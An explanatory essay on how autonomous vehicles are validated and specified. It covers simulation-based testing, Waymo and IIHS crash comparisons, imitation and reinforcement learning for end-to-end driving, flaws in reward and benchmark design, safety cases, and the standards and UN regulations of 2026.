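Choosing which cases to oversample is easy when one pedestrian steps out at one place. It is harder on a busy motorway, where many vehicles interact for minutes and almost everything they do is harmless. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose when a surrounding vehicle should do something dangerous, which vehicle should do it, and what it should do. The rest of the time, the vehicles behave as they do in recorded traffic.

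Reinforcement learning normally works poorly on this task because crashes are so rare that the network gets almost no useful feedback. Feng and colleagues removed the moments in which no crash was near and joined the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps and allowed the network to learn.

In the basic simulation, an automated vehicle drove 400 metres along a two-lane motorway. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic but an average of 91,000 in the trained environment, about 2,100 times fewer. The vehicle crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained environment, but the number of tests fell by a smaller factor because some crashes had much more weight than others, which makes an estimate less precise.

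Feng and colleagues also used test tracks, where a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among simulated vehicles. They report that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across their simulations and track tests. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the technique into an adaptive test method but does not independently check the original figures.

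Feng and colleagues show that their method is "unbiased" in the narrow sense that it gives, on average, the same crash rate as their simulation of ordinary traffic. This does not establish that the simulation matches real roads. The surrounding vehicles were also virtual in the track tests, so these tests probably revealed little about how well the car's cameras work in glare or detect a mirrored lorry.

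### What the robotaxi fleets show

Robotaxis have now driven far enough to test some claims directly. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, examined 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers had.

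Waymo has since updated the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The comparison counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports in the same areas and is weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most.

The figures below follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known.

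| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, so the main doubts are about the benchmark. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also marks a crash's severity as unknown if it hasn't obtained the police report, so the count of three serious crashes may not be final.

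The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police and found 64, which is 68% fewer than for human drivers over the same distance. If it had judged too strictly and missed half of the relevant crashes, the reduction would still be 36%.

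Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warns that federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The researchers counted 50 comparable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate a rate for either.

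Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that "safer than humans" is too low a standard. It also points out that the IIHS study covers only collisions, so it leaves out robotaxis that pass school buses, park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether the cars drive correctly, because crash rates measure only how often some unwanted events occur. A fleet can lower its crash rate while repeatedly breaking the law around school buses.

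Even 271 million miles are too few to compare death rates reliably. At the 2013 American rate, about three people would have died over this distance with human drivers. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. If none of its three serious crashes was fatal, the highest death rate consistent with the record would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human rate. If each crash killed one person, that upper limit would be 2.9. The national rate is a rough benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads.

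Testing may take less time than Kalra and Paddock's figures suggest. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. If its true death rate is 80% below that of human drivers, it could reach the necessary 580 million miles around the end of 2027. Proving a 20% advantage would take more than 50 years at the same pace.

But these miles come from many software versions. Waymo pools them because smaller samples would be less conclusive, and it relies on its safety case to judge each new release. The pooled figures are good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and releasing software has worked so far, but weaker evidence about its latest version.

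### What one more test is worth

After 275 million miles without a death, another million death-free miles lowers the highest plausible death rate by less than half a percent, and halving it takes another 275 million. Extra driving is therefore an inefficient way to strengthen a claim about deaths, though it remains useful for claims about more common events, such as minor injuries or failures to yield.

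How much an extra scenario test adds depends on what the developers have already tried. With ten parameters of five values each, they have 1,125 pairs of values to cover. The first test covers 45 of them, while one of the last may add only one. At that point, the developers may learn more from asking whether they have missed a parameter.

With importance sampling, each run in the crossing example replaces 5,000 ordinary ones. The developers still need four times as many runs to halve the uncertainty.

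Road testing, unlike simulation, can reveal hazards that nobody has thought of. If mirrored lorries cause trouble once in 10 million miles, each million miles of driving has about a 10% chance of including such a case. Once the developers know about the problem, they can add it to the simulator and measure the risk with little effort. But they then have to change the software, and the earlier road miles no longer fully count.

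## Where the specification goes when driving is learned

If engineers write the driving rules by hand, they can point to the line of code that makes the car slow down beside a parked van. A learned driving system learns some or all of its behaviour from data, so there may be no such line. The developers still decide how the car should drive, but mainly through the recordings they select and the formula that scores the software during training.

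### From separate modules to one network

The part that learns is usually a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to make the outputs score better.

In a modular system, networks may handle only perception. They turn camera images into a list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 10 metres ahead", and hand-written software plans the car's path from that list. Engineers can still apply written rules to the planning. The perception network also has a kind of specification, because people have marked the pedestrians in its training and test images.

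An end-to-end system replaces this chain with a single network. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network takes in camera images, navigation commands and the car's own motion, and directly produces the path the car should follow. This lets developers optimise perception, prediction and planning together and rely less on hand-designed interfaces. A list of objects might have no entry for a pair of feet visible under the van, but a network that plans from the image could in principle take them into account.

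Many research systems lie in between. UniAD has separate parts for mapping, tracking and predicting movement, which feed into a planner inside the same network. Vision-language-action models build on a language model, and some generate a text description of the scene before they output a path.

Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 cities before it opened in Las Vegas in September 2026, according to *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Asianet Newsable). Two months later, the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they had driven into work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The company paused freeway rides in every market and calls the pause temporary, according to *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (Digital Journal, 2026).

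A fleet's size and incidents do not show how much of the driving its software has learned. Some end-to-end research systems have also driven on real roads, but Yang and colleagues find the results hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors and scenarios differ. Most published evidence about such systems comes from recordings and simulators.

### Copying recorded drivers

Most end-to-end systems begin with imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce what human drivers did. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

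(1/N) × Σ ℓ(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

N is the number of recorded moments. For each moment i, oᵢ is what the sensors recorded, yᵢ is the path the human driver took next, and π(oᵢ) is the path the network proposes. The loss ℓ measures how far apart the two paths are, for example as a squared distance.

When a network learns to drive from recordings, the desired function is whatever the recorded drivers did. If they passed parked vans at 50 km/h, the car will learn to do the same. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish what drivers do from what people think they ought to do, and the network learns the first. Developers can select recordings of careful drivers, but somebody has to decide which drivers count as careful.

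When recorded drivers disagree, a network trained with a squared loss tends towards their average. Suppose half of them slow to 30 km/h beside the van and half stay at 50. The loss is lowest at about 40 km/h, a speed none of them chose. A car needs about 14 metres to stop from that speed, so it would still hit somebody who steps out 10 metres ahead. A network can avoid this averaging by producing several candidate paths, but the system then needs a way to choose between them.

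The loss also doesn't depend on the consequences of an error. Suppose a driver stopped half a metre before the crossing. A path that ends 1 metre short of that point has the same loss as a path that ends 1 metre past it, although the second leaves the bonnet over the crossing.

Rare dangers have little influence on training because the loss is an average over all recorded moments. Suppose the recordings contain 10 million moments, and somebody steps out from behind a vehicle in 1,000 of them. Even if the network's squared error is 100 times larger in those moments, they contribute only about 1% of the total loss. The network can reduce the loss just as much by following the lane slightly more closely in ordinary traffic as by learning to stop for people.

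Small mistakes can also build on each other, which is called compounding error. Careful drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back there. Once the car drifts, its cameras show views that are rare in the recordings, which makes another mistake more likely.

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it makes an average of 0.06 wrong decisions in a minute. If the first mistake instead makes every later decision wrong, the average rises to about 18. Over T decisions with an error rate of ε, the expected number of wrong decisions is εT in the best case and about εT²/2 in the worst.

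Developers can reduce compounding error by letting the network drive in simulation, running a stronger planner on each situation the network reaches, and adding the planner's outputs to the training data.

A network can also match the recordings for the wrong reason, a problem called causal confusion. At the crossing, it might learn to slow down only when the car in front brakes, because the two usually happen together in the recordings. It would then pass the van at full speed when there is no car in front.

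*NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of the same name, describes an extreme case. About 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, involve simple straight driving. A network that received only data on the car's own motion matched the best systems of its time at predicting the human driver's path, even though it had no camera images and so could not detect pedestrians.

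### Rewarding results

In reinforcement learning, the car tries out manoeuvres, usually in simulation, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. The reward replaces the specification. The car can learn manoeuvres that no recorded driver performed, but only if the reward measures the right things.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for such rewards:

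- Does the reward encourage a particular way of driving instead of measuring results?
- Does it rank two drives in the order that people would?
- Does it accept more risk than people would?
- Can the car exploit a loophole, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress?
- Does it leave out something important, such as the passengers' comfort?
- Does it count the same result twice?
- Did the developers tune it by trial and error?
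- Did they publish all the details of the task?

They applied these checks to 19 publications. In at least 13, the car was rewarded for particular ways of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian. All eight teams that described how they designed their reward used trial and error.

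Nine of the publications gave enough detail to compare the reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the reward for one that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the car that crashes scores higher.

Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving when the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The drunk driver's crash rate is a rough estimate, but the gap is so large that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, so real-world standards do not apply to it.

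An invented reward shows how this happens. Suppose a car earns 100 points per kilometre and loses 200 for a crash. On a 1-kilometre trip, it earns 100 points if it arrives and 50 − 200 = −150 if it crashes halfway. A parked car earns nothing. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked are equally good when:

100p − 150(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 0.6, or three successful trips for every two crashes. The car covers 4 kilometres in those five trips, so driving earns more than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 2 kilometres. If the crash penalty were only 20 points, even a trip that ended in a crash would earn 30 points, which is more than the car would get for staying parked.

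To require a given distance between crashes, the developers have to set the crash penalty to that distance multiplied by the points per kilometre. Burton's figure for German cars is 3.85 million km, so at 100 points per kilometre the penalty would be 385 million points.

One objection is that a car with such a penalty may never learn to drive, because a beginner crashes often and so does best by staying still. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

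A reward with the right penalty could even produce caution that nobody specified. If a car that passes the van at 50 km/h hits somebody on one pass in a million, the expected penalty is 385 points per pass, equal to the reward for 3.85 km of progress, so the car clearly does better by slowing down. But this is hard for the car to learn, because the collision happens only once in a million passes.

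### A score with gates and weights

The NAVSIM benchmark combines unwanted events and desired behaviour in a single formula. It gives the tested system a real recording and asks for a path covering the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along this path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is:

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
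- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road surface and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along its route, as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision at its current speed and direction, and otherwise 1.
- C (comfort) depends on how sharply the car accelerates and brakes.

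If either NC or DAC is zero, the whole score is zero. The remaining terms form a weighted average, so good progress can make up for poor comfort.

The table applies the formula to the crossing, on the assumption that the reference planner passes the van at 50 km/h and that the car that slows down brakes at 3 m/s² to 30 km/h.

| Behaviour over four seconds | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
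| The car stands still in its lane | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| It drives at 50 km/h and hits a pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It passes the van at 50 km/h and nobody is there | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It slows to 30 km/h and nobody is there | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

The formula ranks the stationary car above the crash, so it passes the check that seven of Knox and colleagues' nine rewards failed. It does worse on their check of risk tolerance. A system that crashes in five of every 12 four-second scenes has a crash about every ten seconds. If it drives perfectly in the other seven, it averages 0.58, the same as the stationary car.

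The formula also penalises the careful car for slowing down in case somebody is behind the van. The reference planner has no need to do this because, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes, it has complete information about the scene.

A collision doesn't count against a car that is standing still, and neither do certain collisions from behind, so a car that stops for no reason in front of a lorry keeps its NC score. The benchmark disregards low progress when the reference planner could cover less than 5 metres, so a stationary car can get full marks, which makes sense in a traffic jam. The formula also ignores stop signs and traffic lights.

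Yang and colleagues report that developers use the benchmark score as a training reward as well as to rank systems, and *FlowR2A* (2026) uses it both to construct the reward and to evaluate the result. The formula and its flaws then become part of the specification, including the higher score for passing the van quickly.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced NAVSIM v2, which adds gates for traffic lights and driving direction, and terms for lane keeping and further aspects of comfort. With its weights, the stationary car would score 11/16, or about 0.69, in the initial scene, because it also keeps its lane and does not jolt its passengers.

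The new version also does not count a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one. This allows the car to cross a line to get around an obstacle, but it also means that running a red light does not count as a violation if the human driver ran it too.

### Does driving like a human predict driving well?

Open-loop evaluation compares a planned path with a recording, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the car carries out its decisions in a simulator or on the road, and they affect the situations it faces next. NAVSIM's first version is essentially open-loop because, as *S2Planner* (2026) points out, it queries the planner only once and the other road users don't react to the car.

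Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found almost no correlation between closeness to the human path and closed-loop performance. The four-second score explained about 70% of the variation in closed-loop results. Their two-stage test, which also starts the car from artificial views near the end of its first path, explained about 80%. It partly captures compounding error, because the car has to continue from places the recorded driver never reached.

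*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for end-to-end systems. Its closed-loop benchmark is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes with traffic that reacts to the car. In one comparison of seven systems, UniAD came closest to the human paths but had the second-worst driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, although the figures it lists yield about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value differs reliably from zero.

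Across eight systems, the rank correlation between NAVSIM score and driving score was 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress score alone and 0.45 for the collision score alone. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score, so the lower figure doesn't mean that collisions matter less than progress.

One system, SafeDrive, had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used in this comparison reports slow driving separately.

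However, Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as the open-loop loss fell, among systems with the same architecture. The loss may therefore help a developer compare two versions of one system, but not different designs.

NAVSIM was still in use in November 2026, when *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) described both versions, but the first version no longer separates the best systems well. Human drivers score 94.8 out of 100, but a higher score on four-second plans is not evidence of human-level driving. In the results Yang and colleagues collected, EvaDrive scored 94.9 but completed only 40% of Bench2Drive's routes without an infraction, while AutoVLA scored 89.1 on NAVSIM and completed 58%.

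### Putting the hazards back

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few dangerous situations, so developers add them after the initial training. Yang and colleagues call this stage post-training and describe several ways to do it.

Developers can collect near misses and takeovers, when a human supervisor takes control. A system called TakeAD turns these into pairs of paths, one better and one worse, and training makes the better one more likely. The examples come from real traffic and show where the driving system is weak. But they only cover situations where somebody noticed a problem. A car can pass the van at 50 km/h a thousand times without a near miss, and a robotaxi has nobody on board to take over.

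They can also generate dangerous scenes, much as testers search for critical scenarios. Some use a world model, a network that predicts how a scene would develop if the car acted differently. It can show what would have happened if a pedestrian had stepped out, without putting anyone at risk. Yang and colleagues warn that the model has to get collisions and other people's reactions right, as well as produce realistic images. If its simulated pedestrians never step out from behind vans, the car can't learn from it how to respond to pedestrians who do.

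Another method is to penalise broken rules during training. DriveDPO combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, so that the network learns to avoid paths that look human but are dangerous. Such penalties bring a written specification back into the process, but they are only incentives, and a trained network can still break a rule. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often don't capture whether a car yielded at the right moment, and that a combined score can rise because the car improved on the easiest part of the score.

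Finally, developers can check the network's plans while it drives. The network generates several paths, and a separate program scores them and picks the best. If one path in ten slows down beside the van, at least one of 16 independently generated paths will do so about 81% of the time. If the network never generates a path that slows down, the program can't pick one. Even when such a path is available, a program using the first NAVSIM formula would pick the faster one.

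A stricter check can override the network. It might calculate the minimum distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and brake if the planned path would leave less than that distance. The check applies to every plan, however the network learned to drive, and engineers can read and test the rule separately from the network.

But such a check can only apply the rules it has to what the sensors detect. An RSS check for the car in front does not protect a hidden pedestrian. A speed limit beside hidden kerbs would help, but only if the software recognises that its view is obstructed. If the check uses the same faulty perception as the planner, both will be wrong. The check also needs a safe alternative to the action it rejects, and the Cruise pullover showed that the usual fallback can be the wrong one.

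Extra checks also take time. Yang and colleagues cite a system, Alpamayo-R1, that takes 99 milliseconds to turn sensor data into a plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

### Tracing a crash to a specification

Collin and colleagues argued in 2021 that a fully learned system is hard to validate because it has no explicit specification. If it caused a collision, nobody could trace its behaviour back to a definition of what it should have done, and society might find that unacceptable.

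The claim is right about the inside of the network. No parameter represents the rule "slow down beside hidden kerbs", and Nolte and colleagues note that the parameters interact in ways too complex for people to follow without special methods. Cruise could trace its collision with the articulated bus to a wrong calculation about the bus's front section. If a single network did all the driving, engineers might find no separate calculation to inspect.

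Many end-to-end systems also produce intermediate outputs, such as boxes around the pedestrians they detect, which can help engineers investigate a crash. If a car hits a pedestrian, a missing box is a good lead, but when the box is there, engineers still don't know whether the planner used it. *NAVSIM* gives a reason to doubt that it did. TransFuser, one of the systems it tested, learns to detect objects as a side task. When the researchers removed this task from the training, the driving score stayed at 84.0, so in that system at least, good scores did not depend on learning to draw the boxes.

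Another reply is that a vision-language-action model can explain its actions in words. After a crash, engineers could read that the car "continued because the crossing was clear" and investigate why the model treated the crossing as clear. But the explanation may not describe the real cause. Alpamayo-R1's training penalises explanations that don't match the car's action, which removes obvious contradictions. Yet if the explanation is that the car is slowing for a van, and the car does slow down, the real cause may still be the brake lights ahead. Engineers can test this by removing the van from the image, and if the car still slows down, the explanation was wrong.

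Collin and colleagues propose keeping the specification outside the network. A rulebook scores what the car did, so developers can use machine learning freely as long as the resulting paths score well. An investigator can then establish that the car broke the rule on hidden kerbs, even if nobody can say which parameters were responsible. This answers much of their original objection by providing a definition to judge the crash against, but it doesn't explain why the car broke the rule.

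Investigators can examine a driving system's training for gaps in what the developers specified. They can count how many recorded drivers slowed down beside parked vans, and check whether the reward penalised slowing down there. Either check can reveal a gap of the kind that hand-written software can also have, though it can't prove what caused a particular crash.

The gap is harder to repair in a learned system. If the rules are hand-written, engineers can add a speed limit beside hidden kerbs and work out which other rules it affects. To change a single network, they have to add examples or adjust the reward, then train it again. Retraining alters parameters that the car also uses for merging, turning and stopping at lights, so they have to retest those manoeuvres.

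## How a safety case for a learned driver combines the two

Developers who retrain a driving network have to show that the new version is safe, which they can't do by inspecting its parameters. They can instead write a safety case, an argument that divides a claim about the whole car into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Some of the smaller claims come from hazard analysis and others from the specification of good driving.

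### A safety case for the crossing

Suppose the developers of a robotaxi with an end-to-end network want to show that it is safe at crossings where a parked vehicle hides the kerb. Their top claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk there and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. They support it with two branches. In the hazard branch, they argue that they have identified the ways in which the car could injure somebody at such a crossing and made each of them rare enough. In the behaviour branch, they argue that the car does what its specification requires. A short version, with invented evidence, might look like this:

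| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | At 30 km/h, the car stops for anyone who steps out at least 10 metres ahead | Track tests with a dummy pedestrian at 10 and 15 metres | People very rarely step out closer than that |
| Hazard | The car can still brake if one brake controller fails | Tests in which engineers disable a controller | No single cause disables both controllers |
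| Behaviour | The car slows to 30 km/h beside a hidden kerb | 3,000 recorded approaches, none of them faster | The recorded crossings resemble the others on its routes |
| Behaviour | The car stops for people who want to cross, and drives on within 3 seconds of the crossing becoming clear | Recordings and simulations scored against a formal rule | The rule correctly identifies who wants to cross |

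The hazard branch fails if the list of hazards omits an important one, such as a lorry whose mirrored side makes the kerb look clear. The behaviour branch fails if the specification is wrong. For example, a car may meet a specification to slow to 30 km/h at every hidden kerb, but outside a school where children run out 5 metres ahead, it would need to slow to about 20 km/h.

The branches also depend on each other. The track tests show that the car can stop from 30 km/h, but this is relevant only if the car slows to that speed, which is a claim in the behaviour branch. If the network overlooks one obstruction in ten, the car will pass those obstructions at 50 km/h and hit anyone who steps out 10 metres ahead. The specification, in turn, includes the 30 km/h figure only because somebody considered that a pedestrian might be hidden. The behaviour branch also contains the only evidence that the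 car drives on at all.

The developers can't point to a line of code that sets this speed, so the safety case relies much more on the assumption that the tested crossings resemble the untested ones than it would for hand-written software.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous system. Developers have to address a long list of topics and known pitfalls, from machine learning to maintenance, or justify any they leave out. Independent assessors then check the safety case's argument and evidence. The standard does not prescribe a design, test distance or pass mark.

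The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the crossing, the operator could record how often its cars pass a hidden kerb above 30 km/h. If the developers claimed that this would happen once in 1,000 passes and it happens once in 100, the claim is false, even if no car has hit anyone. The operator could also count how often people step out less than 10 metres ahead, to check the assumption behind the track tests. But a car that overlooks an obstruction won't record that it passed one too fast, so somebody has to look for such cases independently, for example by reviewing a sample of the video.

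ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary standard that ISO published in 2024, deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Nolte and colleagues in *What's Really Different with AI?*, it covers models whose inferences human knowledge does not completely define. That includes trained networks but excludes software that only applies predefined rules. For a trained component, developers need to provide:

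- Data requirements. The recordings might have to include kerbs hidden by vans, hedges and skips, by day and at dusk, with the hidden areas labelled.
- Performance evidence. The developers measure how well the network does on data that they did not use for training, and whether small changes to an image alter its output.
- Monitoring. After release, they check whether performance declines, perhaps because a new type of delivery vehicle has appeared on the streets.

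ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a complete automated driving system (ADS). It is a technical specification rather than a full international standard. It applies to level 3 systems, where a human has to take over on request, and level 4 systems, which need no human to take over within their operational design domain (ODD). A developer could use it to organise the vehicle-level part of the argument and ISO/PAS 8800 for the part about the network, but would still have to work out how well the network must perform for the vehicle to be safe enough.

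### From a detection rate to a risk

Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already analysed the safety of the whole system and written its requirements. The standard does not derive a network's required performance from the risk the vehicle may pose. They cite Troubitsyna and colleagues, who called for research on this connection in 2024.

A simple version of the connection for the crossing is:

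R = e × m × s

- R is the rate of serious injuries.
- e is how often the car meets somebody who steps out 10 metres ahead.
- m is the probability that the network detects her too late.
- s is the share of the resulting collisions that cause a serious injury.

Suppose e is once in 1,000 hours, s is 20%, and the developers accept at most one serious injury of this kind in 10 million hours. Then m can be at most 0.0005. Suppose also that the camera takes three images in the time available, and the car stops if the network detects her in any of them. If the network misses her in a share q of images, and each miss is independent of the others, then m = q³. So q can be at most about 0.079, which means the network has to detect her in at least 92.1% of images.

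The developers now have a requirement they can test. Suppose their network detects pedestrians in 95% of images and therefore passes. Whether the car is safe enough still depends on which images make up the other 5%:

| | Misses occur at random | 1% of people are missed in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Images in which the network misses the pedestrian | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of missing her in all three | 0.0125% | about 1% |
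| Serious injuries | one in 40 million hours | one in about 500,000 hours |

The weak assumption is that misses are independent from one image to the next. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that misses a woman in a dark coat in one image will probably miss her in the next. Cruise's software likewise detected the trapped pedestrian's legs only briefly. If misses are concentrated on certain people, the same detection rate can produce 80 times as many injuries, which is 20 times the limit in this example.

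The developers can avoid this assumption by counting missed people instead of missed images. To show with 95% confidence that m is below 0.0005, they would need about 6,000 encounters without a miss, and those encounters would have to resemble the ones on the road. The other two factors also depend on how the car drives. At 50 km/h, for example, more collisions would cause serious injuries, and the car would sometimes hit people even when the network detected them at once.

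### Does machine learning break the V?

Nolte and colleagues cite a 2024 talk in which Philip Koopman said that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". In the V-shaped development process, careful design gives engineers good reason to expect, before testing, that the car is safe, and the tests confirm or refute that expectation. If a network learns from data, engineers don't design the steps between the requirement and the behaviour, so the tests have to provide most of the confidence, which can take an impractical amount of driving.

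Nolte and colleagues reply that factors other than machine learning also undermine the V-model. They use a model by Burton and Herd (2023) that traces uncertainty through a system. It is uncertain whether a safety claim is true because the environment is complex and unpredictable, the sensors have limited range and resolution, and the system has to decide with incomplete information. Developers can reduce this uncertainty but can never eliminate the part that comes from an open world.

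This part affects every ADS, however engineers build it. A programmer who writes the planning rules by hand also has to know that people may step out from behind a van. Nolte and colleagues therefore regard the need to describe the range of situations as common to all such systems, even though much of the literature presents it as a problem of AI. They accept that other problems are specific to trained networks:

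- Engineers can't check the structure of a network as they would check an ordinary design.
- A slight change in the input can greatly change the output.
- It is hard to explain why a network produced a particular output.
- Developers have to show that the training data are sufficient, including their labels and how often each type of object appears.

They illustrate their approach with a pedestrian about to step out between parked cars. The analysts begin with the vehicle's dangerous behaviour, which is following the lane too fast to brake in time. At this stage, it doesn't matter whether the cause is an electrical fault, a weak sensor, a badly trained network or a missing requirement, so one analysis can serve all the relevant standards.

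The analysts then look for causes and find that the specification doesn't mention hidden areas. They add hidden areas to the description of the car's surroundings and extend the existing competency of responding to vulnerable road users to include people the car can't see. If networks handle perception and planning, this creates a requirement for training data with labelled hidden areas. A reviewer can trace that requirement back to the pedestrian.

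Nolte and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Developers should assess what each AI standard contributes at each stage of development. Definitions of AI differ, and the one in the EU's AI Act is so broad that it could cover any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules.
- They should analyse the ODD, the desired behaviour and the necessary competencies thoroughly before choosing a technology, and use this as a common starting point for functional safety, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and AI safety.
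- Researchers and standards bodies should develop better methods for defining behaviour and competencies.
- Researchers should work out how to break vehicle-level safety measures down into measures for components and networks.

They also want developers to document their assumptions, check them against what happens on the road, and in severe cases ground the fleet until they fix the problem.

The reply is convincing about the origin of the van problem. If nobody specifies a speed beside hidden kerbs, both hand-written and learned systems can pass too fast. But the reply answers only part of Koopman's objection. A requirement for labelled hidden areas ensures that the network is trained on examples of them, but not that it slows down for them. The TransFuser experiment suggested that a network can learn to label things without its driving depending on the labels. Nolte and colleagues describe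 their example as hypothetical and their approach as a starting point, so there is no evidence yet of how much the approach improves a trained system.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators have now made the safety case central to international rules on automated driving. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle standards, adopted two closely related texts. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that there are two because they fall under different international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement for places such as the EU and Japan, where authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and is a template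 that each country may turn into national law.

Under these rules, an ADS must pose no unreasonable risk and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The top claim therefore combines a limit on harm with a standard of good driving, as in the crossing example. Manufacturers must support it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. In the UN meeting reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explains that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria.

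The accompanying guidance distinguishes nominal, critical and failure situations. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes performance requirements from the January draft of the GTR, and at the crossing they might apply as follows:

- In a nominal situation, somebody waits in plain view. The car has to detect and respond to her, obey traffic law and not cause a collision.
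- In a critical situation, a child runs out from behind the van. If the car can't avoid hitting him, it must aim to make the collision less severe.
- In a failure situation, a brake controller stops working. The car needs a fallback, such as a redundant controller or a controlled stop.

Sidley notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The quoted wording doesn't specify how fast the car may approach the van or when a car "causes" a collision. If a robotaxi at 50 km/h hits the child, its manufacturer might blame him for running out. The comparison with a careful driver makes that defence harder, because a careful driver would have slowed down, but the manufacturer first has to define a careful driver.

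The rules now call a minimal risk condition a "mitigated risk condition", which meets Koopman's objection to the old name but doesn't settle what the car should do after a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK submitted a list of open questions in September 2026 about how to define this state, how to assess its risks and what the manufacturer has to do afterwards.

Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities for managing safety from development until after release. It extends to suppliers and service providers. This matters for failures that no test of the car alone would reveal, such as when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off.

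### What counts as proof of careful driving

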